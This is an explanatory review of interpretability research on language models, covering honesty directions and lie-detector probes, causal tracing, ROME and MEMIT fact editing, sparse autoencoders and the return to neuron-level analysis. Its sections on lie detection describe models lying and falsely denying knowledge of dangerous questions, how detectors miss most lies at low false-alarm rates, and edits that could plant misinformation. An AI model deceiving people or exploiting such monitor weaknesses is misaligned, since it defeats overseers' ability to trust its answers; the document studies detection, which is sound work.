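Zou and colleagues also used the direction to change models' answers. When they subtracted it from the activations, a model's answer for the highest mountain changed from the correct one, Mount Everest, to one in the United States. Adding it made a model give the right answer despite instructions to lie. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding the direction raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Calculating a new difference for each question raised accuracy to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation.

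These interventions also help researchers choose between directions. When the researchers looked for a direction representing how desirable a situation is, the one that classified situations most accurately had almost no effect on the model's behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it. A direction that classifies accurately may therefore have nothing to do with how the model produces its answers.

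### Lie detectors under harder tests

If Zou's detector learned from instructions, it may have learned to recognise obedience. A true statement after "be dishonest" disobeys the instruction, so honesty and compliance always went together in his training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated honesty from compliance. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction.

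They scored the results by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks true answers above false ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. Zou's probe scored 0.069 on this test, so it almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as the more honest one.

Zou's probe had scored 0.921 on an easier test. The researchers had the model play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared its answers with those it gave as an ordinary assistant. But only the false answers followed a character prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe's score fell to 0.824, and some other published probes fell below chance. Von Klinski and colleagues count playing a flat-earther on request as lying because a user would read the same falsehood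 either way, though this is debatable.

The researchers also built their own probe. Its training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and they labelled the answers by whether they were correct rather than by whether they followed the instruction. This probe scored 0.980 on the characters, 0.976 when the prompts matched, and 1.000 when true answers broke an instruction. The last score is the least impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove the confusion between being correct and following instructions. The result with matching prompts is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters. But another probe did almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions in the model Gemma 4 and scored only 0.171 on the characters with matching prompts, so there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

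Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested another approach in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models produced themselves. They subtracted a model's average activations while it played honest characters from its average while it played deceptive ones. On three of the four models, the resulting direction ranked lies above honest answers across the benchmark more reliably than probes trained on a single kind of lie, but it failed on the fourth, Qwen.

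The hardest lies to detect were those in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it could answer. Here the direction mostly responded to phrases like "I do not know", whether or not they were true. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question so that the two sets would not differ in the wording of the reply. This direction separated false denials from identically worded true ones in two of the models, barely did so in a third, and failed in the last.

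For monitoring, catching many lies with few false alarms matters more than ranking. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. At that setting, a company that checked a million honest answers a day would still get 10,000 false alarms daily.

### Causal tracing

Bau and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find where in a network a single fact comes from. Hutson explains it with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The original paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), uses the Space Needle in Seattle, but the steps are the same.

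1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "basketball". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the lists of numbers that represent "Michael Jordan" before the first layer. The model no longer has a clear subject, and the probability of "basketball" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved piece of the clean run, for example the activations at the token "Jordan" after layer 15. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.

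If the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, restoring that piece has an effect of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The researchers repeat the third step for every token and layer to map which pieces have a large effect.

In Scientific American's version, the second prompt is "blah blah blah plays the sport of". This conveys the idea, but it replaces the name with other words, whereas Meng and colleagues keep the name and add noise to its numerical representation. Their two runs therefore have the same tokens in the same positions, so each saved activation can be restored at the matching position. Hutson also says that the researchers restore activations until the model gives the original answer. They actually measured how much each restoration raised that answer's probability, and a single restoration often recovered only part of what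 the noise had removed.

For about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the blocks of neurons in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks look up facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

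### Editing facts with ROME and MEMIT

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact in one of the middle blocks, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Each block contains two tables of weights, the first of which produces the activations of the block's neurons, while the second turns those activations into the block's output. ROME treats the second table, W, as a kind of dictionary. The activations for "Michael Jordan" are the key, k, and the output is the value, v, which holds what the model associates with him.

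Suppose the new fact is that Jordan plays baseball. ROME first finds k by averaging the activations at the end of his name over a number of short texts. It then searches for an output v that would make the model say "baseball" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Michael Jordan is a". Finally, it changes the table so that k produces v:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

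The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the researchers want and the current output. C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change away from combinations common to many other subjects.

In a small example, W is (4, 7), Jordan's key is (1, 0), and C has no effect. The output for Jordan is 4. If the researchers want 9, then Λ is 5 and the new table is (9, 7). The output for an athlete with the key (0, 1) stays at 7. But for an athlete with the key (0.5, 1), which overlaps with Jordan's, the output rises from 9 to 11.5, so an edit can also affect other subjects whose keys overlap with the edited one.

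The researchers tested ROME on 2,000 deliberately false facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| | Original prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
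| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Further training with small changes only | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

This mostly supports Hutson's description of the edits as specific and general, although a few spread to similar subjects. But an edit is narrower than a person's change of mind because it works in only one direction. After an edit that links the Space Needle to Paris, a prompt that starts with the city and asks for its landmark needs a separate edit. Volunteers also found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models given further training with small changes.

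The table that ROME adds is always one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer someone has edited. That could be useful, because Meng and colleagues warn that people might use such edits to plant misinformation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer.

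ROME changes one fact at a time. For the bulk edits that Hutson mentions, the same group developed MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. When inserting a single fact, the two methods differ only in this spreading.

### Peter Hase's objection

Meng and colleagues also supported their account by trying ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, the edits worked best in roughly the places where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this was also true of individual facts. If tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easier to edit in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

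They tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing often placed facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still worked.

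ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got the same result when they measured success with rephrased prompts or by the effect on similar subjects. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

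Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate part of a brain and a movement follows, since stimulating other areas might have triggered the same movement.

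Hase told Hutson that he still finds causal tracing informative, and his paper credits it with showing that the last token of the subject is important. He objects to using it to decide which layer to edit, or using a successful edit to prove that the tracing was right. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger models might behave differently.

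## Breaking neurons down into single concepts

Zou began with honesty and Bau with known facts, and both searched for the internal activity behind them. Other researchers work from the bottom up. They try to work out what each neuron represents and hope to use the answers to explain the model's behaviour. In a 2022 note, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The model's parameters are like the program, and a neuron, or a direction across several neurons, is like one of its variables, which have to be understood before anyone can follow the program.

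### Neurons with several jobs

Neurons are often poor units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that Hutson describes, gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

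The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons. French text gives activations of (1, 0), computer code gives (0, 1) and recipes give (1, 1). Each neuron responds to two unrelated things, but together they identify the topic if only one is present. Code with French comments would also give (1, 1), so later layers would receive the same input as for a recipe. Superposition is therefore useful only if few concepts are active at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains.

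*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons too. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common topics, each with its own next word, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for one topic, the model predicts that topic's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two topics, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This argument, along with failed experiments, persuaded the researchers that they could not simply design a language model with one concept per neuron, so they decided to take ordinary models apart after training.

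### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning describes each set of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long learned list. Each feature is a direction across the neurons and ideally stands for one concept. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and their main list had 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

To learn the list, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, takes the 512 activations, x, and calculates how active each feature is:

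fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the encoder's list of weights for feature i, b and cᵢ are constants, and ReLU is the function that turns negative totals into zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the active features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, scaled to a length of 1. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce a loss with two parts:

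loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild 512 numbers from 4,096 features in endless ways, most of them meaningless.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from the French and code features, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use the recipe feature alone, with an activity of about 1.41, because that feature's direction is about (0.71, 0.71). Both solutions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the recipe feature. Choosing that feature is usually right if French and code rarely occur together, but it is wrong for code with French comments.

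The researchers trained the autoencoder on 8 billion sets of activations and only then looked at which texts activated each feature, so, unlike someone training a probe, they did not have to choose the concepts in advance.

### What the features respond to

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. When Bricken and colleagues switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random starting point. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

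The researchers chose that example because it was easy to check. For a broader test, one of them rated a sample of features and neurons on a 14-point scale. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis. The features also preserved much of what the neurons did. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as removing the neurons.

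The 79% figure overstates how complete the features are, because removing a whole layer of neurons is a very low standard for comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

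Hutson's statement that the features respond to "just one concept" is also too strong. Only 25% of the tokens that weakly activated the Arabic feature were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that strongly activated it. Several other features also responded to Arabic, including one that responded to the prefix "al-" when the main feature did not. A larger list of features can split one feature into several narrower ones, so what counts as a single concept depends partly on the list's length.

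Another worry is that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random, as Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The evidence for the Arabic feature is stronger, because switching it off had the expected effect on the model's output. A feature that only looks meaningful may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

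### From a toy model to Claude

Zou doubted that a toy model could reveal much about sophisticated behaviour. The objection was fair when Hutson's article appeared, because a one-layer model can do little more than continue simple patterns.

Anthropic partly answered this a week later in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers raised that feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, describes similar work on an open model in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*.

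The list was still far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

A list of concepts also doesn't explain how a model reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which then contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. When writing rhyming poetry, the model often activated features for a possible rhyme before writing the line that would end with it.

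This is much closer to the sophisticated behaviour Zou had in mind. But the researchers traced a simplified copy of the model, in which learned features replaced the neurons, and judged that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Worse than a simple probe

If features correspond to real concepts, they should help with practical tasks such as spotting dangerous requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on types of prompt missing from its training data. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

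Goodfire ran into the same problem. In the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discuss why features are sometimes worse at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data than classifiers trained on raw activations.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants a better detector, but they don't show that the features are meaningless. A probe needs labelled examples of a known problem, so a list of features may still help researchers notice a problem that nobody was looking for.

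### The return to single neurons

In 2026 some researchers began to question whether neurons needed untangling. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of autoencoder features.

The challenge that drew the most attention came from Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he says that he and Olah misread the image-recognition circuit that introduced the idea. He blames the design of early networks for much of the apparent mess. He had found almost no neurons he could interpret in the last layer of Inception v1, an old image model. After he retrained the model with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that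 layer were easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata offers preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can do different jobs. Counted this way, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A main job can include offshoots. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one counts concepts. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as extra concepts under a strict standard.

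*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the researcher now thinks a famous neuron responded to both cats and cars because they share a V shape. It also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

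In November, Anthropic published separate evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with religion, but its only effect on the output is to add "John".

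Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. But a neuron that added one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not raise this figure, and the J-lens could miss a contribution that has no obvious word.

These findings mostly count concepts differently from the 2023 study rather than contradicting it. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer model and asked whether a person could find a common theme in the texts that activated a neuron. Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations and counts related offshoots as part of one function, while Shone and Dunlap look at outputs. A neuron like the one for "John" could fail Bricken's test and pass the others. Modern models also have far more neurons to divide concepts among.

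Researchers disagree about the cause, however. Cammarata argues that when a network has too few neurons, each one covers a broader concept, such as all cars instead of one type, rather than packing unrelated concepts together. It is hard to see what broader concept would cover citations, web requests and Korean text.

Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

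inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of how it chose one word would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of activations, however clear each of them was.

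In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Models that explain neurons

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers have tried giving the job to LLMs. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 in three steps:

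1. GPT-4 saw passages of text along with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation at each token.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. A perfect match would score 1.

Only about 1,000 explanations, or roughly 0.3% of the neurons, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. The method also worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* separately tested explanations on GPT-2 XL and found that even GPT-4's most confident ones had high error rates. Changing the neurons had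 little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts those neurons supposedly represented.

Newer systems do much better. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that propose a description of a neuron and run experiments to test it. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though it only had to distinguish such passages from random text, which is fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

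Some neurons still have more than one use, such as one that responds mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A description based on typical text can easily miss the rarer use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the same tests run on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get around its safety training. A model is most likely to do something its developers did not expect in these cases.
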